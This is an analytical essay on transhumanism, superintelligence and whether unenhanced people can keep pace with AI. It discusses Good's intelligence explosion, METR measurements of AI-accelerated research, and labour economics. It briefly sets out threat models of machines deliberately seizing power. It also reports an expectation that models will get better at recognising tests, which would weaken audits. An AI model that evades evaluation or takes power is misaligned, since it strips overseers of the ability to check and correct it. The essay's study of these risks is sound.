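# Superhuman Machines, Unenhanced Humans and the Case Against Radical Human Transformation

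## The proposals to transform human beings and the fears they raised

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. Its adherents look forward to far longer lives, far greater intelligence and, in some versions, an existence outside the biological body. Critics since 2000 have mostly had two worries. The first is that machines, or people who had transformed themselves, might become so much more intelligent than everyone else that ordinary people would lose their livelihoods, their political standing or any real influence over events. The second is that people who transformed themselves to avoid that fate might lose much of what they had hoped to keep.

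The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* tentatively traces it to the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, who in 1957 wanted a name for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a whole. He described this as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Later transhumanists were less committed to "man remaining man". *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, published by the movement's main organisation, Humanity+, looks forward to humans becoming "something no longer accurately described as human", and the dispute is largely about this later ambition.

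Transhumanists also have to address the history of eugenics, an earlier and uglier programme of human improvement. Under American eugenics laws, officials forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and the German programme ended in mass murder. After the Second World War, few people would defend state plans to improve human beings. Present-day transhumanists would leave the decision to individuals and parents instead. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* says they want enhancement technologies to be widely available and each person to have broad discretion over which to use. It uses the name "bioconservatives" for writers who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature, including Leon Kass, Bill McKibben and Francis Fukuyama.

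### What the terms mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field that matters. A machine that surpassed the best physicians, engineers, lawyers and generals at their own work would be a superintelligence. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, was not one because it could only play chess. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a superintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

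Enhancement is harder to define because there is no sharp line between it and medicine. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) defines therapy as the treatment of injury, disease or disability, and enhancement as the use of technology to increase an unimpaired capacity. He also adopts the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between moderate enhancement, which improves significant abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings, and radical enhancement, which improves them to levels far beyond that. For example, repairing a runner's torn tendon is therapy. A genetic modification that gave an average runner the ability of today's elite athletes would be moderate enhancement, and a device inside the body that let someone run like a cheetah would be radical enhancement. Agar's examples of the top of the human range are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain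 Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997.

Blackford admits that some cases are hard to classify. A drug that let a sprinter run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds might count as either a moderate or a radical enhancement. Ageing is harder still, because an engineer might reasonably regard it as a disease, and halting it would then be therapy however long the patient lived. Most writers on the subject nevertheless treat very long life as a standard example of enhancement, and Blackford does the same, with some reservations. The arguments that matter here concern clearly radical cases, such as a life of a thousand years.

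Radical enhancement might produce posthumans. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond the maximum that any current human being could reach without new technology. The three capacities he lists are remaining healthy and active, thinking, and responding emotionally to life and to other people. A person of ordinary intelligence who stayed in full health for three centuries would therefore qualify. On its face, the definition would also include a machine built from scratch, so it helps to add that a posthuman is descended or converted from human beings. Bostrom's fuller example is a person celebrating a 170th birthday who has invented new art forms and talks with friends in a language that grew out of English and expresses thoughts unenhanced people could not have.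 It is hard to picture how far beyond us such a being might be. *Transhumanist Values* compares our position to that of a chimpanzee, which lacks the means to understand what human ambitions or philosophies are like.

Two routes to posthumanity rely on computers. Merging means joining a human mind to machine intelligence, through brain implants or by gradually replacing parts of the brain. A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) considers a chess player whose brain contains a chip with Deep Blue's full capacity, including its 700,000 stored games and its ability to evaluate 200 million positions. Such a player could play Deep Blue on equal terms.

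Uploading means copying the organisation of a brain into a computer with the aim of continuing the person there. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* describes how this might be done. Technicians would first scan a particular brain in sufficient detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. From the scan they would reconstruct its network of neurons and combine this with computational models of the different types of neuron. They would then run the result on a powerful computer, and the resulting mind could inhabit a robot body or a virtual world. Slicing a brain destroys it, so the person would survive only if the running program were the same person and not just a likeness. Transhumanists disagree about whether it would be.

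### The writers and whom they were answering

The idea that humanity might divide goes back at least to 1929, when the British scientist J. D. Bernal predicted a conflict between "humanizers" and "mechanizers" that would split the species in two. Forecasts with dates came towards the end of the century. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

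Two technologists gave the forecast its best-known forms. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988 and *Robot* about a decade later. Ray Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the blind, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, which predicted that humans would gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology. Their most famous reader was Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) understood Moravec to believe that robots would eventually succeed us and that humans faced extinction. Kurzweil was more hopeful, but even he thought humanity's chances of survival were only better than even.

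Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle and Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil maintained that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always filed sentient robots under science fiction, and it disturbed him to hear a man with Kurzweil's record treat them as a near-term possibility. (It may be noted that Searle's objection, even if correct, would not have been much comfort. It bears on whether anyone would survive the fusion, and hardly at all on whether machines could outperform people.)

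Joy had spent his career building technology and did not oppose it in general. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine that can copy itself may multiply and escape all control. Joy gave one sentence to the danger that genetic engineering could divide humanity into "separate and unequal species" and so threaten democratic equality. He went on to say that his own major concern with genetic engineering was narrower, that it gave people the power to make a plague.

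Francis Fukuyama, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University and a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, started from the sentence that Joy had passed over. Biotechnology was his main target in *Our Posthuman Future: Consequences of the Biotechnology Revolution* (2002), and it remained so two years later, when the journal *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers which idea would pose the greatest threat to human welfare. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, chose the transhumanist movement and argued that its first victim might be equality. His argument concerned mood-altering drugs, substances that build muscle or erase memories, prenatal genetic screening and gene therapy, not intelligent machines. People might accept these one at a time, he argued, without noticing the moral harm. Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, wrote a reply for the same journal. *Transhumanism*, from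 the American magazine *Reason*, also defended the movement, arguing that it is human to strive to be more than human.

Agar, an ethicist at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, defended parents who wished to enhance their future children in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), where he argued against Kass and McKibben. By 2010 he had partly changed his mind. In *Humanity's End*, he argued that people should reject radical enhancement because it threatens experiences and relationships that they properly value as human beings. *Book review* (Bronstein, 2010) lists the four advocates the book argues against: Kurzweil on machine intelligence, Aubrey de Grey on the defeat of ageing, Bostrom on the moral case, and the sociologist James Hughes on the politics of a society that humans and posthumans would share. Agar then summarised his case in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), for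 a journal whose readers, as he acknowledged, included some of radical enhancement's most committed supporters. He still accepts moderate enhancement, so the bioconservative label fits him poorly.

### The dilemma

Fukuyama asked, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" Joy thought that a person uploaded into a machine (he wrote "downloaded") would probably not be the same person afterwards, or even human. Together, these concerns raise a dilemma that neither essay sets out in full. If machines or enhanced people pull far ahead, those who stay as they are may face poverty, subjection or irrelevance, while those who change enough to keep up may lose the equal rights, values or ties to other people that they wanted to protect.

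The obvious compromise is moderate enhancement, which stops close to the best that human beings can do now. But Good defined his machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human, so it would still be far ahead even if everyone alive had Einstein's intellect. Anyone who means to match it by self-improvement therefore needs radical enhancement, the kind to which Agar objects. It does not follow that people must match such a machine to live well or keep their rights, and much of the later argument depends on whether they must.

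Some people deny that the change would be a loss. When Joy raised his worries with the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That is probably true of many changes, but people can get used to losses too. Bostrom gives a more substantial answer. He holds that posthuman lives could be very good by standards most people already accept, since they already spend heavily on staying alive and healthy.

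Another option is not to build the machines, since the dilemma arises only if something surpasses unenhanced humans. Joy preferred a policy he called relinquishment, which would limit the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. But a ban on superintelligent machines alone would solve only part of the problem, because enhanced people could still put pressure on their unenhanced neighbours. To remove that pressure, a society would have to restrain radical enhancement too.

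### Three fears

Within a few paragraphs, Joy's essay raises the fears that robots could displace humanity, that the species could divide into unequal branches, and that a person could cease to be human by entering a machine. Each of these could happen without the others.

Machines could dominate humans even if no one were enhanced. In the scenario that Joy quotes from Moravec, robotic industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space until biological humans cannot afford the necessities of life, even if no robot wishes them harm.

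Enhanced people could dominate others without intelligent machines. Gene therapy or drugs might be enough if only some people had them. At worst, the result would be the tyranny of posthumans over humans that Agar warns against. Fukuyama raises an earlier concern about what rights enhanced people would claim, and what rights they would actually have, compared with everyone else. This concern is about moral status, the standing by which a being's interests count morally and by which it may hold rights. Unequal moral status would be a serious matter even if enhanced people ruled kindly.

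The third fear, of loss through one's own transformation, does not depend on some people dominating others. If every person on Earth received the same radical enhancement on the same day, nobody could dominate anyone else, yet everyone might have lost something. Bostrom's own account of becoming posthuman suggests what that could be. At an early stage, with capacities still inside the human range, the subject gives up weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football and finds new friends for conversations that now seem more significant. Bostrom counts this as part of a life that has improved by any reasonable criteria. A reader who sides with Agar may question whether leaving the old friends behind was an improvement. Agar's warning that the most drastic ways of boosting the mind could kill the person who tries them also belongs here, since the harm would come from the procedure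 and not from anyone's rule.

The classification is imperfect. Kurzweil's book reproduced a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, and Joy was dismayed to find some merit in its reasoning. In one of the passage's scenarios, a tiny elite rules through machines it controls. The rulers are human, and nothing in the passage requires them to be enhanced.

Still, separating the fears helps in judging replies, because a reply can answer one fear without answering another. Bostrom's 2008 paper distinguishes objections about social consequences, such as inequality or conflict between humans and posthumans, from objections that posthuman lives would be worse or that we could not benefit from them. He sets the social objections aside and argues only against the others, so his argument could succeed completely without showing that unenhanced people would be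 safe. Equal access to enhancement would make a ruling class of posthumans less likely, but if Agar is right about what radical enhancement destroys, it would spread that loss to everyone who accepted enhancement.

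## What it would mean for people to be unable to keep up

The fears that machines will displace people and that enhanced people will dominate the rest both assume that unenhanced people will fall behind. Falling behind can mean at least four things. People may do a task worse than a machine, or equally well but more slowly. They may also stop understanding what the machines are doing, or become unable to check the machines' work and correct its errors.

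People can fall behind machines in skill, speed, understanding or the ability to correct mistakes, and one can happen without the others. No chess player can beat the best chess programs, but any club player can confirm that a program's moves are legal and that it has won. A translator may need a day for a document that software translates in seconds. If her version is just as good, she is only slower, and she can still find the software's mistakes. An engineer may understand every line of a trading program but be unable to stop a run of mistaken orders before it ruins her firm.

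People can also sometimes check work they no longer understand. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported on a claimed proof by Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's AI model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, a person would need over 200 hours to read the short version and about 24 working years to read the long one, and might still not see why the theorem was true. But the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people would only have to satisfy themselves that the checking program was sound and that the statement it checked really was the Riemann hypothesis. Most work, including most medicine and law, has no such checker.

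### Good's argument, and Kurzweil's

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 takes only a few sentences. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine (Good's word for a superintelligence) would far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
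4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, which leaves open whether anyone will ever build such a machine. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not refute his argument, which is about what would follow once the machine existed.

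Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step, because a machine could surpass every human engineer and still fail to improve on itself. A partial answer is that human engineers designed the machine, so a far better designer should be able to design a better one, unless the machine is already close to the limit of what is possible. But this yields only one improvement. An explosion needs a long run of them, each large enough to make the next possible without a great delay, and nothing in Good's definition guarantees that.

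If Good's argument works, it shows that people would fall behind machines in performance and probably in pace. He left open whether people could still check the machines' work. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The loop he described, in which machines design better machines, could also start from less than he assumed, since a machine that excelled only at AI research might be enough.

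Kurzweil made a related claim in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that machines with access to their own designs would improve themselves in a cycle that unaided human intelligence could not follow. "Follow" is ambiguous. No physicist can read every new paper in physics, so in one sense individuals already fail to follow science, but they can still rely on other specialists to explain and test what they have missed. Kurzweil's claim is much more serious if it means that no group of unenhanced people, however well organised, could explain and test the machines' discoveries. He thought people could avoid the problem by merging with machines, which is a separate question.

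### A mind a thousand times faster

Suppose that a machine thinks exactly as well as a good engineer but 1,000 times as fast. It does a year's thinking in less than nine hours. A colleague who takes one minute to answer a question delays it by the equivalent of almost 17 hours. A supervisor who goes home on Friday evening and returns on Monday morning has about seven years of its work to review. A human engineer of equal skill could not keep up, and checking the machine's work would soon become impractical too.

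Speed does not by itself make a mind more able. Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight. Thinking is also only one part of most projects. If developing a drug takes one year of thought and four years of trials, a machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast shortens the project from five years to four years and nine hours. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and is done *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For the drug, *p* is 0.2, so the project goes about 1.25 times as fast. Even if thinking took up nine tenths of the time, the same machine would make the project go a little under 10 times as fast.

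Institutions also add delays. Courts have to hear witnesses and legislatures have to debate, and people may have good reasons for not wanting either to go faster. A very fast thinker could reduce some of the wait for experimental results by choosing better experiments or simulating them. AI research is easier to speed up this way than medicine because its experiments run on computers. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists two possible constraints on automated research at OpenAI: the supply of computing power, and work that is hard to automate and so takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

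### How well machines perform

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. A horizon of three hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person three hours. The model itself may take more or less time than that, so the horizon measures its performance, not its speed.

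Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's horizon estimates up to last spring: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy", and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to estimate an upper limit.

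METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and still warned that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to figures from the news site The Information, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

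The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the series to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

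Like METR's series, the Epoch Capabilities Index measures performance. It combines results from many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains it, estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, the gain has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success, so these rates imply that the horizon doubles roughly every four months.

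Critics reply that both measures overstate what the machines can do. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 per cent is a low standard of success and that METR's graph covers only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores every task and that hardly any task penalises mistakes or requires dealing with other agents. The objection about software is weaker, since METR's *Featured Research* describes an analysis of nine other benchmarks, in fields including mathematics, robotics and driving, that found broadly similar rates of improvement. Witkin's objection that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to answer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on work inside AI companies to estimate that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks,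 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours at the same standard in early 2026.

Part of this gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might work up to ten times as fast. But Naam finds gaps of more than thirty times and thinks they are growing. OpenAI's staff may have given the models harder work as the models improved, in which case the success rates in his data would understate the progress. Still, a model that can do a week's work in a test may be unreliable on fifteen minutes' work in an office.

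### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If Good's loop has begun, it should show up first in the companies that build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) went from 23 to 46 per cent success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also differed widely between kinds of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Staff told OpenAI that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people.

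The most direct evidence about pace comes from Anthropic, where METR's researchers spent eleven weeks interviewing staff and examining unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration,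 although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress does not show a sustained doubling of the pace of research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and came to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration may hold only for tasks a computer can grade, or that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. METR also thought causes other than AI contributed a good deal in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much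 of the acceleration. OpenAI credits its own steep gains in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

Outsiders cannot determine how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

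Researchers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, six times METR's figure for the pace of progress. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers more widely, its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

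Measuring research progress by counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this need not mean an eightfold gain in research, though not all of his colleagues accept his assumptions. By the formula used for the drug trial, a researcher who spends half her time on things other than coding would only double her pace even if coding were instantaneous.

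Forecasts differ as much as the readings of the evidence. Earlier in 2026 Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November Todd had extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Naam expects much slower progress on real work. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a modest speed-up in 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, but METR's central estimate is well above that.

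Zvi thinks that research at Anthropic has accelerated several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid automation. But Naam finds that the scenario's estimate of the length of real tasks AI can complete was more than a hundred times too high. Both could be right, since a company can speed up its research by giving machines thousands of short tasks under human direction.

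### Understanding and checking

None of these measurements directly tests whether people still understand what the machines are doing. We have a little more evidence on whether people can check the machines' work, and so far it is mixed. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design evaluations that its researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, so they could still tell that the models had performed badly.

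Checking is harder when poor work looks finished. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. If an agent saves someone four hours of writing but its work takes three hours to check, the person saves only one hour. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current methods of auditing models to get worse as models get better at recognising tests. If he is right, people could lose the ability to check some machines before those machines surpass them at most tasks.

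### Is there one thing to fall behind in?

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, proposes a single measure of intelligence, based on how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. This suggests an answer to the objection that intelligence may not be one quantity, in which case it makes no sense to speak of machines having far more of it. The objection draws on examples like the calculator, which multiplies better than any mathematician and can do nothing else. On Pachocki's logarithmic scale, where lower scores are better, abilities that nobody had designed separately appeared as scores improved. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason through a problem in steps, and striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8.

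The measure tracks a surprising range of abilities, but it misses others. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training that the measure does not cover. Good's argument does not depend on it. His definition compares machines with people activity by activity, so a machine that won every comparison would be ahead whether or not the activities had anything in common.

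Current AI models outperform people on some tests and do worse on others. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best models scored 93 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, against 81.2 for human experts. The best model at reading analogue clocks scored 50.1 per cent, against 90.1 for people. This unevenness is good evidence that superintelligence does not yet exist, but much weaker evidence that people will keep up. Software can replace an accountant even if she reads clocks better than it does, and a machine that cannot read clocks might still design a better machine. Unevenness in the skills needed for AI research would matter more to Good's loop. If models write excellent code but choose poor experiments, people are still needed, and their pace limits how fast the loop can run.

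Good's loop also requires that improvements not shrink too quickly. If each generation of machines improves on the last by 50 per cent, ability after ten generations is nearly 58 times its starting level. If the improvement starts at 50 per cent but halves with each generation, ability never reaches 2.4 times its starting level.

One experiment gives some support to the pessimistic case. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human work in the contest cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to make the training faster. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4 per cent. METR had previously observed that agents can beat people on small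 budgets but fall behind as budgets grow and the work gets harder.

But newer models have since replaced those two, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year. It was not confident, because new information had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. Even if returns eventually shrink, the loop might stop only after machines had passed the best human researchers, in which case people would still be unable to keep up.

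## How superior intelligence could become domination

Beating people at a task gives a machine no power over them. Chess programs have been stronger than every grandmaster for about two decades without gaining any control over grandmasters. An argument that superior machines would rule or starve people must therefore explain how this would happen, and writers have proposed three ways. Machines might outbid people for what people need to live. People might come to rely on machines so heavily that nobody could overrule them. Or a machine might deliberately take power because doing so would help it reach its goals.

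Machines could outbid people without having any goals of their own, since this requires only that the machines be productive and that there be a market. To seize power, they would need goals, the ability to plan and the means to overcome resistance.

### Competition for the means of life

Moravec thought that robots could displace people the way one group of animals displaces another. In a passage of *Robot* that Joy quotes, he wrote that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. His example was South America, where he said the mammals were once marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. In his account, after the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two Americas, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, though their metabolisms and nervous systems were only slightly more effective.

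His economic argument, built on this analogy, has four premises. Robot industries can make more valuable use of matter, energy and space than people can. They compete with one another for these resources, so prices rise to what robot industries are willing to pay. People need some of these resources to live. And people cannot cover the price with anything they own or could sell. If all four premises are true, people would die out.

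The analogy is the weaker part. The imbalance that Moravec described is real. *A 10-million-year biogeographic holding pen primed the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Tseng, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 217 living genera of South American land mammals descend from North American founders, while only four living North American genera have South American ancestry. But many of the southern natives were not marsupials, and the exchange was very slow. Tseng and colleagues nearly doubled the number of fossil records from Mexico, compared them with records from the rest of the Americas, and found that northern mammals began to gather in Mexico about 10 million years ago. Some moved south between 7 and 3 million years ago, and the large waves of migration began only about 2.8 million years ago. South America was already losing native groups in the early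 part of that period, while others, including sloths and the armoured glyptodonts, produced new genera between 5 and 4 million years ago.

The best test of Moravec's claim is the sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of the marsupials that were South America's main mammalian predators. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* explains that the similarity between sparassodonts and northern carnivores, which both included fox-like and sabre-toothed forms, led biologists to suspect that the northern carnivores had outcompeted them. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, tested this on the fossil record of 66 sparassodont species. Extinctions began to outnumber new species about 17 million years ago, some 10 million years before the first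 northern carnivores, omnivorous members of the raccoon family, arrived. The cats, dogs and weasels that might have been serious rivals came only after the last sparassodont had died. Tarquini and colleagues found that the sparassodonts' extinction rate was linked to falling numbers of prey species, a cooling climate and the rise of the Andes, but not to the diversity of other predators.

The Conversation describes a study led by the palaeontologist Juan Carrillo, which drew on about 20,000 fossils and also traced the imbalance to early extinctions in the south. The article calls the older story of superior northern animals a relic of colonial history, which may go a little too far. Carrillo's own summary, *The puzzling history of South American mammals* in TheScienceBreaker, suggests that many southern mammals could not survive the arrival of more efficient predators with larger brains,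 but leaves the cause of the extinctions open. Tseng and colleagues also think that some southern animals may have competed badly. Competition may well have driven some species extinct, but there is no good evidence that a slight superiority wiped out a continent's marsupials in a few thousand years.

Moravec mentioned a much better precedent in passing: how humans have treated other species. People have driven many animals to extinction by turning forest into farmland, usually without wishing them harm. This is close to what he feared from robots, since a more capable species put the land to a use it valued more. But those animals could not earn wages, own land or vote. Whether people would share their fate depends on how much wages, land and votes would protect them.

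### Whether trade would protect people

Economists usually answer the claim that people would have nothing to sell with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better producer's time is limited and time spent on one task can't be spent on another. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare trade between people and superintelligence to trade between ants and humans. However small and weak the ants are, a human with better things to do might find it worthwhile to employ them.

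Suppose that in an hour a machine can make either 10 units of A or 5 units of B, while a person can make only 1 unit of either. For each unit of B, the machine could have made 2 units of A, while the person could have made only 1. If the person makes a unit of B and trades it to the machine's owner for 1.5 units of A, the person ends up with 1.5 units of A instead of 1, and the owner gives up 1.5 instead of 2. So the person still has a job, although the machine could do it five times as fast, which shows that superior machines don't necessarily leave people with nothing to sell.

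But nobody will pay the person more than 2 units of A for an hour's work, because another machine could make a unit of B at that cost. Suppose a robot factory could use the land and energy that keep the person alive to make 3 units of A for every hour the person works. Competition among factories will push the price of that land and energy up to about 3. The person earns at most 2, so they cannot afford to live, even though trade has left both sides better off than they would have been without it.

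Something like this has happened to horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived. He observes that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed.

Better machines could leave the person better or worse off. If machines become four times as good at making A and no better at making B, making a unit of B now means giving up 8 units of A, and the ceiling on the wage rises from 2 to 8. The person could live on that if subsistence still required 3. But if the same improvement lets a factory get four times as much A from each plot of land, subsistence rises to 12, which is above the ceiling. Comparative advantage guarantees that there are gains from trade, but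 they may be too small to live on.

### What recent economic models add

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines wages in an economy where computing power keeps growing and AI can do every kind of work, given enough of it. It finds that a worker could earn no more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If it takes 10 units of computing power to replace an hour of a nurse's work, and each unit could otherwise produce $4 worth of goods, the nurse can earn at most $40 an hour. This is the ceiling from the example above, with computing power in place of A.

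Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth cannot do without, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the rest of the economy expands. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. He concludes that machines will eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If people specialised in one bottleneck and left the others to machines, the machines' output would keep growing while the human contribution stayed the same, and the shortage would become so costly that somebody would automate the human part as well.

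People might continue to do supplementary work forever. Fortune (2026) reported this as the finding that most of what people do is not important enough to automate. Restrepo's reason is that so many people would already be available for such work that their wages would be too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

He also shows how people could keep their wages and still become economically insignificant. Let *H* be the computing power it would take to replace all human work and *Q* the computing power the economy has. Labour's share of income cannot exceed *H* / (*Q* + *H*). If *H* and *Q* are both 100, workers receive at most half of all income, and if *Q* then grows to 9,900, their maximum share falls to 1 per cent, even if nobody's pay has fallen.

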